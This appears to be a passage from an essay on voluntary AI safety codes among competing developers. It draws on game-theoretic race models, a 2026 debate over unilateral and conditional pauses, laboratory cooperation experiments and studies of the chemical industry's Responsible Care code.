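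The maximum ability, *μ*, determines how far recklessness can make up for being less capable. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being reckless while the other is careful. If *μ* is 3, recklessness makes up for only a third of the largest possible gap in ability.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its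 expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The equilibrium safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where the gain and loss balance, or total safety if that value exceeds 1.

With six teams, a *μ* of 3 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving either the enmity or the number of teams would bring every team up to total safety, because only the product of the two, *en*, matters here.

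The formulas differ when teams know more. With *μ* at 3 they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 57% | 60% |
| Six teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 27% | 38% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. Having fewer teams usually does too, but when each team knows only its own capability, having more teams can make disaster less likely. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 6, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

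Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions if it is far ahead of the second team, but it cuts them if that team is close behind. With low enmity and a low *μ*, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a seemingly opposite result, that an evaluator inside each company makes restraint easier to sustain. Their firms can respond to each other's conduct as they go, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* run a single race and can't punish anyone for cutting corners, so they can use what they learn only to decide how reckless to be. A code might get most of the benefit and less of the harm if evaluators told rivals whether a company was keeping its promises, without revealing how good its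 unreleased models were. This would be hard with a promise to slow down, because the evaluator would have to report on the company's progress.

### One careful team

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to move away from the equilibrium but don't model them, and they don't examine a team that holds back alone. Their model can handle that case with a little more arithmetic. For example, one of the six hostile teams that know nobody's capability could promise total safety while staying in the race.

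If the other five teams ignore the promise, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 17 per cent to about 6 per cent, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the others believe the promise and adjust to the weaker competition, they raise their own safety levels to about 0.56, and the chance of disaster falls to 41 per cent. If the careful team drops out and the others see it, the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

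So in this model, most of what one team achieves by holding back comes from its rivals' reaction. The careful team is worse off either way. Its expected payoff falls from 0.083 to about 0.065 if its rivals believe it, and to 0.056 if they don't.

All these percentages depend on numbers that nobody has measured, above all *μ*. Every team in the model also has the same motives and range of ability, which matters a great deal for the arguments about real companies.

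### Commitments with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), by The Anh Han and colleagues, finds that regulation can backfire if it punishes everyone who takes risks in such a race. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful strategies instead of calculating the best move in advance, so less successful strategies die out.

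Blanket punishment could do harm, as some invented figures show. Suppose a new AI product is worth 100 to society, but the delay needed to develop it safely reduces that to 70. Developing it quickly avoids the delay but risks losing the full 100. If the risk is 10 per cent, the quick route is worth 90 on average, so a fine that forces everyone to be safe leaves society 20 worse off. If the risk is 50 per cent, the quick route is worth only 50 on average, and the same fine leaves society 20 better off. A regulator that can't tell these two cases apart will sometimes punish developers for moving quickly when that would benefit society.

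In Han and colleagues' model, each developer can act independently or enter a binding agreement to act safely. Either the other developers or an institution can sanction those that break the agreement. With such sanctions, voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario the paper considers.

The word "voluntary" in the title could mislead readers who are thinking of AI codes, because only joining is voluntary in this model. Developers that join are penalized if they break their commitment. The finding therefore supports commitments backed by a penalty, but it is not evidence that a pledge works when nobody will punish violations. Without the penalty, a developer that pledges and then races does at least as well as one that races openly, so others would probably copy it.

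There is some hope for codes without a regulator because peers can punish a developer that breaks its commitments, but they would have to detect the breach and have something to withhold. Nvidia, for instance, could in principle refuse to sell chips to a fellow signatory of the White House accord that broke its commitments, but nothing in the accord provides for this, and Nvidia would lose a customer. Peer punishment also wouldn't apply to developers that never pledge.

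In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identify conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust that the others will cooperate too, and the rest concern payoffs. In the six-developer example, cooperation becomes more likely if the payoff from restraint by all six rises above 2.5, the loss from restraining oneself alone falls below 2.5, the payoff from exploiting the other five falls below 5, or the payoff when all six are reckless falls below 0. Some of these conditions can be changed without an enforcer. A unilateral pause exposes a company to the full loss from restraining itself alone, while a conditional pause reduces that loss but requires more trust.

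### The case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, several writers on AI safety argued about which kind of pause to ask for. Most would prefer a mutual one. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, even call mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. The writers disagreed about what a careful company should do while its rivals carry on.

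In his essay *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander rejects a position he named SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, AI companies that take the dangers seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, employees who take them seriously should quit, and countries that take them seriously should restrict AI on their own. His definition appears in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply by another blogger, Zvi.

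Zvi summarizes Alexander's argument against stopping alone, though he disagrees with it. Alexander thinks a global pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best and deserves support, but probably won't happen. Much of the hope for a good outcome therefore rests on Plan C, which covers everything else. Under Plan C, it helps if the companies building the most powerful models care about making them safe. If the careful companies stop and their careful employees leave, the race continues without them. So stopping alone to promote Plan A hurts Plan C, and Alexander thinks it may hurt Plan A too.

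In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes a description of Plan C, in which the careful companies build the dangerous model with as much of a lead as possible, use that lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them.

Alexander's case for staying in the race works only if the careful company is much safer than whoever would replace it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all cut corners equally because they face the same pressure, so the race becomes safer when one leaves. Alexander's case therefore depends on a company that stays cautious under competition. Vitalik doubts the whole approach because in practice it matches the plan of people who simply want their own side to win. Both plans have "the good guys" accelerate, so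 if three companies each think they are the careful one, all three will race.

A lead also helps only if the developer can use it to improve safety. Alexander and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how likely that is in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, and neither had a measurement to settle it. Alexander put the chance that "a really good Plan C+" would work at 90 per cent or more. He started from his overall estimate of a 25 per cent chance of doom and cut it by a little more than half, because a really good plan would be better than what he expects to happen. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem of controlling such systems with a lead of six to twelve months.

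Alexander also assumes that rivals keep up their pace when a careful company stops, which may be wrong if they depend on copying that company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would reduce the country's lead less than people think, because Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from. But this argument is about the American industry as a whole, and if only one American company stopped, followers could copy the others.

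Zvi concedes that carrying out SURA in full would hurt Plan C, but he thinks one more resignation or one limited pause could either help or hurt it. He also has a moral objection that can't be answered with a race model. He thinks "If I don't do it, someone else will" does not excuse building something that might kill everyone.

Alexander is less opposed to pauses than his essay's title suggests. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog, the supporter of a pause proposes that China and the United States slow down together and grows exasperated because the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral halt. In a later reply to Vitalik, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said his first choice was a mutual pause that includes governments and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies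 might fail to arrange one. On the six-developer numbers, such a group would need at least four members before restraint benefited any of them.

### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied on 3 November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the stronger version he describes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026), a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. It keeps the staff and moves them to safety research and products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition for the whole industry, and offers to adapt that definition later with other companies and governments. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

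If one developer pauses, others might follow, because the pause gives rivals and governments more reason to believe its warnings and shows rivals that at least one competitor is willing to stop. Any company can say that its models frighten it, but one that only wanted to look responsible would be reluctant to give up money by halting training.

How much one developer's pause helps depends on the game. In an assurance game, a visible pause removes part of the other developers' doubt about whether their rivals will pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals may believe the pause is real and still carry on, because it makes their own recklessness slightly safer. A comment in the online discussion *AI pause will likely backfire* takes this more pessimistic view, arguing that a lone pause isn't credible without assurances and gives the least responsible developers an advantage.

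Outsiders also need to be able to see the pause. When Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed a training run, the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. A rival could interpret such an announcement as caution, technical trouble or publicity.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes another way for an example to spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei's experience is weak evidence that pauses would spread the same way, because a rival gives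 up little by copying a practice that attracts staff and would give up far more by halting its main research programme.

Irving's other main point is that a pause can be reversible. The company keeps its researchers, computers and customers, so it can start again if nobody follows, which limits the loss. In the six-developer example, a developer that restrains itself alone for one quarter loses 2.5. If all the others then follow permanently, it gains 2.5 in every later quarter. Those gains are worth 22.5 in total if each quarter counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance that the others follow is above one in nine.

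That calculation leaves out the ground a developer may lose to competitors while it pauses. Suppose the same quarter's delay also lowers the developer's chance of winning a final prize worth 1,000 by two percentage points. The cost of the pause rises from 2.5 to 22.5, and the pause breaks even only if success is certain. Irving's case therefore relies on the lost ground being small or recoverable, and restarting the computers doesn't by itself recover it.

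People also disagree about whether a pause of the whole industry could be reversed. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI development stopping for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, because investment depends on momentum and investors are easily scared. Such a slump is less of a worry if only one company pauses, since money would keep flowing to its rivals. But its own investors may move to those rivals, which may make it hard for the company to restart.

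### Why "we will if they will" is hard to act on

A promise to stop if others stop appears easier to obtain than an actual halt, because a company gives up nothing on the day it signs. Irving disagrees, because the company must eventually act on the promise.

To stop when its rivals stop, a developer must first decide what counts as stopping. One rival may end its large training runs but continue small experiments, and another may call the same work product development. The developer then has to find out what its rivals are doing, mostly from announcements, leaks and the dates of new models. Finally, its executives have to halt a profitable programme based on what they infer about their competitors' behaviour and intentions. Irving thinks companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has a much clearer reason to stop.

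Irving's claim about how companies behave is plausible but unproved, and there is some evidence against it. As Rodriguez points out, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. OpenAI was evidently willing to base its conduct on a judgement about a rival. But that judgement would let it do less for safety, and a company may demand much stronger proof before it gives up revenue.

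The condition for a pause can also be so demanding that it is never met. Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down applied only if every rival slowed down too. *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. A condition that named three or four companies would be easier to meet, but the signatories would have to tolerate free riders outside the group.

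Irving's own plan has the same difficulty. The company resumes training unless its pause causes others to pause, so someone still has to judge whether the others have paused and whether they did so because of its example. The evidence is just as ambiguous as before, but the company's position while it decides is different.

| | Unilateral pause with no condition | Irving's reversible pause | Conditional pause |
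|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The company | The company | Nobody, until the named others agree or stop |
| While the evidence about rivals is unclear | It stays stopped | It stays stopped until it decides to resume | It keeps training |
| If nobody follows | It loses ground for as long as it holds out | It loses the ground given up before it resumes | It loses nothing |
| What has to be true for it to work | Its example, or its absence, makes the race safer | Rivals respond before the lost ground becomes too costly | Companies can verify one another and will act on what they find |

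A company could avoid the judgement by fixing a restart date in advance and extending the pause only if named rivals had publicly stopped by then. It would know how long its first commitment lasted, and outsiders could check whether it kept to the timetable if an evaluator had access to its training runs. But if the restart date is published, rivals also know how long they need to wait. If the pause is short, their easiest response is to keep training until it ends.

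## Laboratory experiments on cooperation without enforcement

The developers in these models do whatever earns them the most or copy whoever is doing best. Real people often behave differently. Economists have studied this for decades with games in which a selfish player would break every promise. The players are usually students who play for cash and decide in private. In the games most like a voluntary code, players can promise one another anything, and the experimenter doesn't enforce the promises.

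### Talk and punishment

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword "are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested talk alone, punishment alone, and one conversation followed by repeated chances to punish. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the design and gives figures from the team's 1994 book.

Eight players share a resource, which could stand for a fishing ground or a forest. In every round each player has 10 or 25 tokens and divides them between the shared resource and a safe investment with a fixed return. The group earns most when it puts 36 tokens into the resource in total. Selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, and this overuse would cut their gain to 39 per cent of the maximum. With 25 tokens each, the players did as follows:

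| What players could do | Share of the maximum gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punish, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt punishment | 93% | 90% |

Players could punish someone by paying a fee to have the experimenter deduct a fine from that person's earnings. Players who couldn't talk punished each other so much that the fees and fines exceeded the resulting gains. Some seem to have been retaliating against people they suspected of fining them.

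The last row includes only groups that voted for punishment, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, their members broke the agreement only 4 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent after a single conversation without punishment. The players decided whom to fine, but the experimenter enforced payment. An AI company could refuse to pay a fine that its rivals imposed.

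Talking helped players find the best strategy, and it also let them agree on what each would do and scold the group when the totals showed that somebody had cheated. In an experiment Ostrom describes, Moir simply announced the strategy that would earn the group most, and behaviour changed for only one round.

The form of communication also affects cooperation. In a 2010 meta-analysis of many experiments, Daniel Balliet found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect for this kind of research. Face-to-face discussion raised it much more than written messages did. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) cite Balliet's work as evidence for free conversation. But they also list several experiments in which players could only announce their intentions, and average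 contributions didn't rise. A published AI code resembles such an announcement, so the private talks behind it may increase cooperation more than the text does.

Researchers disagree about how much punishment increases cooperation when people can already talk to each other. *Covenants with and without a Sword* reported that talk and punishment worked best together in the game it used. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reported a later experiment in which informal agreements increased cooperation but punishment by other players didn't, whether or not they could talk. Hobbes's claim that agreements need an enforcer was therefore wrong for small groups in a laboratory, at least for the length of an experiment.

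### Why goodwill runs down

In the standard version of another experiment, the public goods game, players can't talk. Fehr and Gächter ran it with groups of four in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000). Each player receives 20 tokens a round and can keep them or put them in a common pot. Each token in the pot earns every member 0.4 tokens, so the giver loses 0.6 although the group gains 0.6 overall. Without punishment, players give a fair amount at first, then gradually less, and most give little or nothing in the tenth and last round.

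Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who will cooperate if others do, but want to give a little less than the others, so selfishness alone doesn't explain it. If everyone gives 90 per cent of what the others gave last time, contributions that start at 20 tokens fall to about 7 after ten more rounds, although nobody set out to free-ride. AI companies that judge how much testing is reasonable by looking at their rivals could lower their standards in the same gradual way.

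When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions stopped declining. In groups that stayed together, they rose close to the maximum. Fehr and Gächter found that the further a player fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished that player. In a second experiment, published in *Nature* in 2002, they reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. People still paid to punish free riders, although they could gain nothing from it later.

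That finding partly answers Barrett's worry that players would rather forgive a cheat than carry out a costly threat. People who are angry enough will pay to punish a cheat. Executives can get angry too, but they have to justify the expense of punishment to a board.

Anger at cheats also isn't enough to sustain cooperation if the punishment is weak. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied how much income a punished player lost for a given amount spent by the punisher. Strong punishment led to nearly full contributions. Below a certain strength, punishment didn't stop contributions from declining, and it sometimes left the group worse off than no punishment at all. A code that relies on peer pressure therefore needs members that can hurt a cheat badly while losing little themselves. Public criticism is easy for members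 to make, but it may not hurt a cheat enough to sustain cooperation.

### Promises to avert a disaster

In those games, each contribution does a little good, whereas AI codes are supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game about preventing one in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six students received €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The group needed €120, half of its total money. If it fell short, each player had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the version, of losing whatever they had kept. The students couldn't talk to one another.

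Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. The failures at the lower risks make sense. At 50 per cent, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails expects to keep €20, the same as a player who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds. At 90 per cent, the player who pays nothing expects to keep only €4 if the group fails, yet half the groups still failed. A shared interest in avoiding disaster wasn't enough when players could not discuss a plan or be sure the others would pay.

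Communication helps in such games, but unevenly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which it improved outcomes, even in culturally mixed groups. It worked by helping cooperative players keep cooperating when their group had fallen behind, and did not sway determined free riders.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players make promises and varied what the players knew about the danger. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

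In other versions, the students didn't know the size of the loss (anything from €10 to €20), the number of chips needed (anything from 100 to 200), or both. The totals below are averages per group.

| What was uncertain | Target proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
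| Chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the students who knew where the danger began, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know bought fewer. The groups that didn't know proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought half as many chips.

If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student will buy 15 too, because they cost €6 and without them every player loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. It is worth €2 to all ten players together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

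On those payoffs, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the possible range is less than about 16 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists. They found that groups cooperated when uncertainty was below the line and failed to cooperate when it was above. Research that narrows the danger zone for AI only slightly might therefore not change how companies behave, because uncertainty would still be above the line.

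Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did not reduce cooperation. But even the smallest possible loss was €10, more than the €6 cost of a fair share, so the students always knew that a disaster would be worth avoiding, which some AI developers may doubt.

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. The other nine had bought roughly the minimum, leaving no margin, so one student's shortfall caused the disaster.

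### Does it help to review the pledges?

Some supporters of voluntary codes hope that publicity can substitute for penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this idea after the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and review one another's progress. They put 195 students into groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones to contribute over two stages. Disaster, which cost each student €20, was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer. The risk then fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. In this range, contributing one more expensive chip cost a student €1 and returned €0.45 to that student and €2.25 to the group as a whole, so this was a prisoner's dilemma too.

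Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded one another after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. They used the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the grades didn't affect anyone's earnings.

Review raised the targets and pledges but had much less effect on what people gave. When the grading came after the pledges or between the stages, contributions didn't differ significantly from those without review. When students knew that grading would come at the end, they contributed 19 per cent more, and the average risk of disaster fell from 84 to 62 per cent. That improvement would be valuable if real, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. With only nine or ten groups in each condition, the experiment was too small to show whether review has a modest effect or none.

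The students' grades for each other were sensible. Once they could see contributions, they stopped giving better grades for large pledges, and at the end they gave worse grades to people who had pledged a lot, since those people often had not contributed what they promised. They were more lenient with themselves, giving their own conduct an average grade of 2.4, while their peers gave it 3.6 (lower is better). Companies that review their own compliance with a code will probably be lenient too.

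Early free riders greatly reduced cooperation. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had almost no early free riders. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 per group, and their cooperative members gave less in the second stage after seeing what the free riders had done. Transparency doesn't always help a code of conduct, because it also shows honest members that others are cheating.

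Review can also fail because nobody promised much. Del Ponte and colleagues recruited 371 people in Singapore to play an online game in groups of three for 18 rounds. Each person chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Producing more earned more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. The group would do best if each member produced 19.2 units, while selfish players would each produce 25.8.

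After three ordinary rounds, members of some groups could make pledges, vote on them and each decide whether to join the resulting agreement. Without penalties or grading, average production was 23.6 units, against 23.5 in groups without any agreement. Participants joined 85 per cent of the time, and those who joined kept their pledges about 90 per cent of the time, but only a third of the pledges were below what the person had already been producing.

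A fine for each unit produced above the pledge raised compliance to 98 per cent but didn't reduce production either. People could avoid the fine by not joining or by promising little, and fewer than one in five of those who joined pledged to produce less than they usually did. An enforcer who can only hold people to promises they wrote themselves may therefore achieve very little. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness because companies choose their own thresholds, so a company could comply fully without changing its plans.

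A common promise may work better than individual ones. Del Ponte and colleagues describe an experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels in which players contributed more when they negotiated one commitment for the whole group than when each submitted their own. The comparison didn't include groups with no commitments, so it doesn't show whether either kind of promise raises contributions.

### Games about AI races

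All this evidence comes from games about fish, chips and abstract production. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is much closer to the subject, and its main finding is in the title. That fits the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that weaker teams take more risks. A developer that pauses may fall behind and then cut corners to catch up, which would undo some of the benefit of the pause. But the 2026 finding comes from one idealised experiment, which doesn't measure how a company would behave.

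Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise in which players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the outcomes of their choices. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They report that races were destabilising and that players repeatedly reached international agreements, which often proved fragile.

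These games are far weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments. Nobody randomly assigned which games would have a code, the players had no money at risk, and the facilitators' beliefs about AI influenced what happened. Such a game can reveal a problem that a code's drafters hadn't thought of, such as a stolen model that ruins an agreement, but not how likely that problem is.

### From students to companies

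Most of these experiments had between three and ten players, about as many as there are frontier developers. The differences between conditions probably apply to companies better than the percentages do. Companies could reasonably be expected to cooperate more if they could talk regularly and knew where the danger began, but not to keep 98 per cent of their promises.

Ostrom's players had much less at stake than AI companies do, earning only $15 to $25 for the whole session. Her results also suggest that cooperation weakens as temptation grows. With regular conversations, players reached 99 per cent of the maximum gain when they had 10 tokens each, but only 73 per cent when they had 25. Ostrom compares the two cases to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chain saws. Talk alone would probably be even less reliable among companies that could gain billions of dollars from a breach.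 However, they also have more to lose from a disaster, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

The experimenters also removed several difficulties that AI companies face. They showed everyone accurate results, at no cost, right after each round. They usually gave all players the same resources, and no outsider could ruin the result. None of the games about shared resources or climate had a permanent prize for whoever got ahead. A student who keeps a promise gives up only their own money, while a chief executive has to answer to investors. These differences mostly make cooperation harder for companies than for students, so the failures in the laboratory are probably more informative than the successes.

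AI companies could copy one successful design without a regulator. In an experiment by Cherry and McEvoy, described by Del Ponte and colleagues, students handed over deposits in advance and lost them if they broke the agreement, which took effect only if everyone joined. Contributions rose significantly. AI companies could each give a neutral third party a deposit large enough to outweigh the profit from a breach. They would still have to agree on who decides whether a breach has occurred, which the experimenter's computer did for the students.

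## Studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Trade associations have asked much more of competing companies than the experimenters asked of their students, because the companies had to follow a common code for years. In some industries the government collects pollution or accident figures from companies whether or not they follow the code, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

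Much of this research concerns Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, created the code in 1989 and required all its members to follow it. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have regulated their members in this way only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

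*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's code that prescribed procedures but let each company decide what results to aim for. The code listed more than a hundred management practices. One called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said that it would expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so.

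Supporters still had reasons to expect results. Chief executives would not want to look bad in front of their peers, and the association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press slow ones to improve. Companies could also learn methods from each other that reduced both waste and costs.

### Who joins

A simple comparison of members with outsiders can be badly misleading, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose dirty plants emit 100 tonnes a year and clean ones 50, and adopting a code cuts a plant's emissions by a tenth. If only the owners of dirty plants join, members' plants emit 90 tonnes and outsiders' 50, so the code appears to increase emissions. If only the owners of clean plants join, members' plants emit 45 tonnes and outsiders' 100, so the code appears far more effective than it is.

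Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the worse candidates. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable badge, which may calm its critics and help it show in court that it wasn't negligent. Moral hazard is the danger that a company makes less effort once it has the badge.

King and Lenox could test for both because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members were larger and better known than non-members, which fits Olson's theory because such companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members also polluted more than similar companies and tended to work in the dirtier parts of the industry, as would be expected under adverse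 selection.

Members didn't catch up with outsiders after they joined. Once the code began, outsiders' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The gap was narrower when measured plant by plant, with a rise of 13 points for outsiders and 6 for members. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so anyone who looked only at members' falling emissions could have mistaken the general trend for the effect of the code.

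King and Lenox are more confident that the code did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it. When they compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and outsiders could have been due to chance. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The code may even have led outsiders to improve by drawing public attention to them, a benefit that comparing them with members would miss.

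### A better comparison

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox had not fully solved the selection problem. Few plants changed their membership status during the period, so there were few cases in which to compare a company with itself over time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead looked for an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study.

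The study estimated the code's effect on a plant by using pressure on the company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The company now has less to do to meet the code, so it is more likely to join, and membership covers its plant in Louisiana too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up the Louisiana plant. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons become cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the code is probably the cause. The method fails if a company that develops a cleaner process for one plant can use it cheaply at another.

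An early draft of the study found no reduction in pollution per employee and, in a few versions of the analysis, a rise of 7 to 9 per cent. The final version, published in 2013, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Emissions across all plants in the sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of the average decline. Companies that eased the pressure on themselves by joining may have felt less need to spend money on cleaner equipment.

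The code does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up its programme. King and Lenox had pointed out that a code might improve an industry's image without improving its conduct. A village that overfishes has fewer fish to catch, but a chemical company suffers from its own pollution mainly through its reputation, and a trade association can work on public opinion directly. AI companies could also be tempted to improve their image instead of their conduct when the harms they cause fall on other people.

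### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. After they corrected for selection, the code appeared to prevent such accidents, although members' uncorrected rate was higher than non-members' (1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12).

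The instrument for membership was the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law already required it to cut. A company with a large share could join the code at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The share should affect accidents only through membership, because equipment that captures toxic fumes doesn't stop workers from falling or tanks from exploding. With this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 per cent. A second method, which compared members' plants with similar plants outside the code, put the figure at only 0.66.

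The smaller estimate is more believable. The larger one implies that members' plants would have had about 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the code, nearly four times the outsiders' actual rate. It is based on only 304 accidents and is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Even the smaller estimate would mean that the code prevented more than a quarter of members' accidents, although matching can't correct for unmeasured differences.

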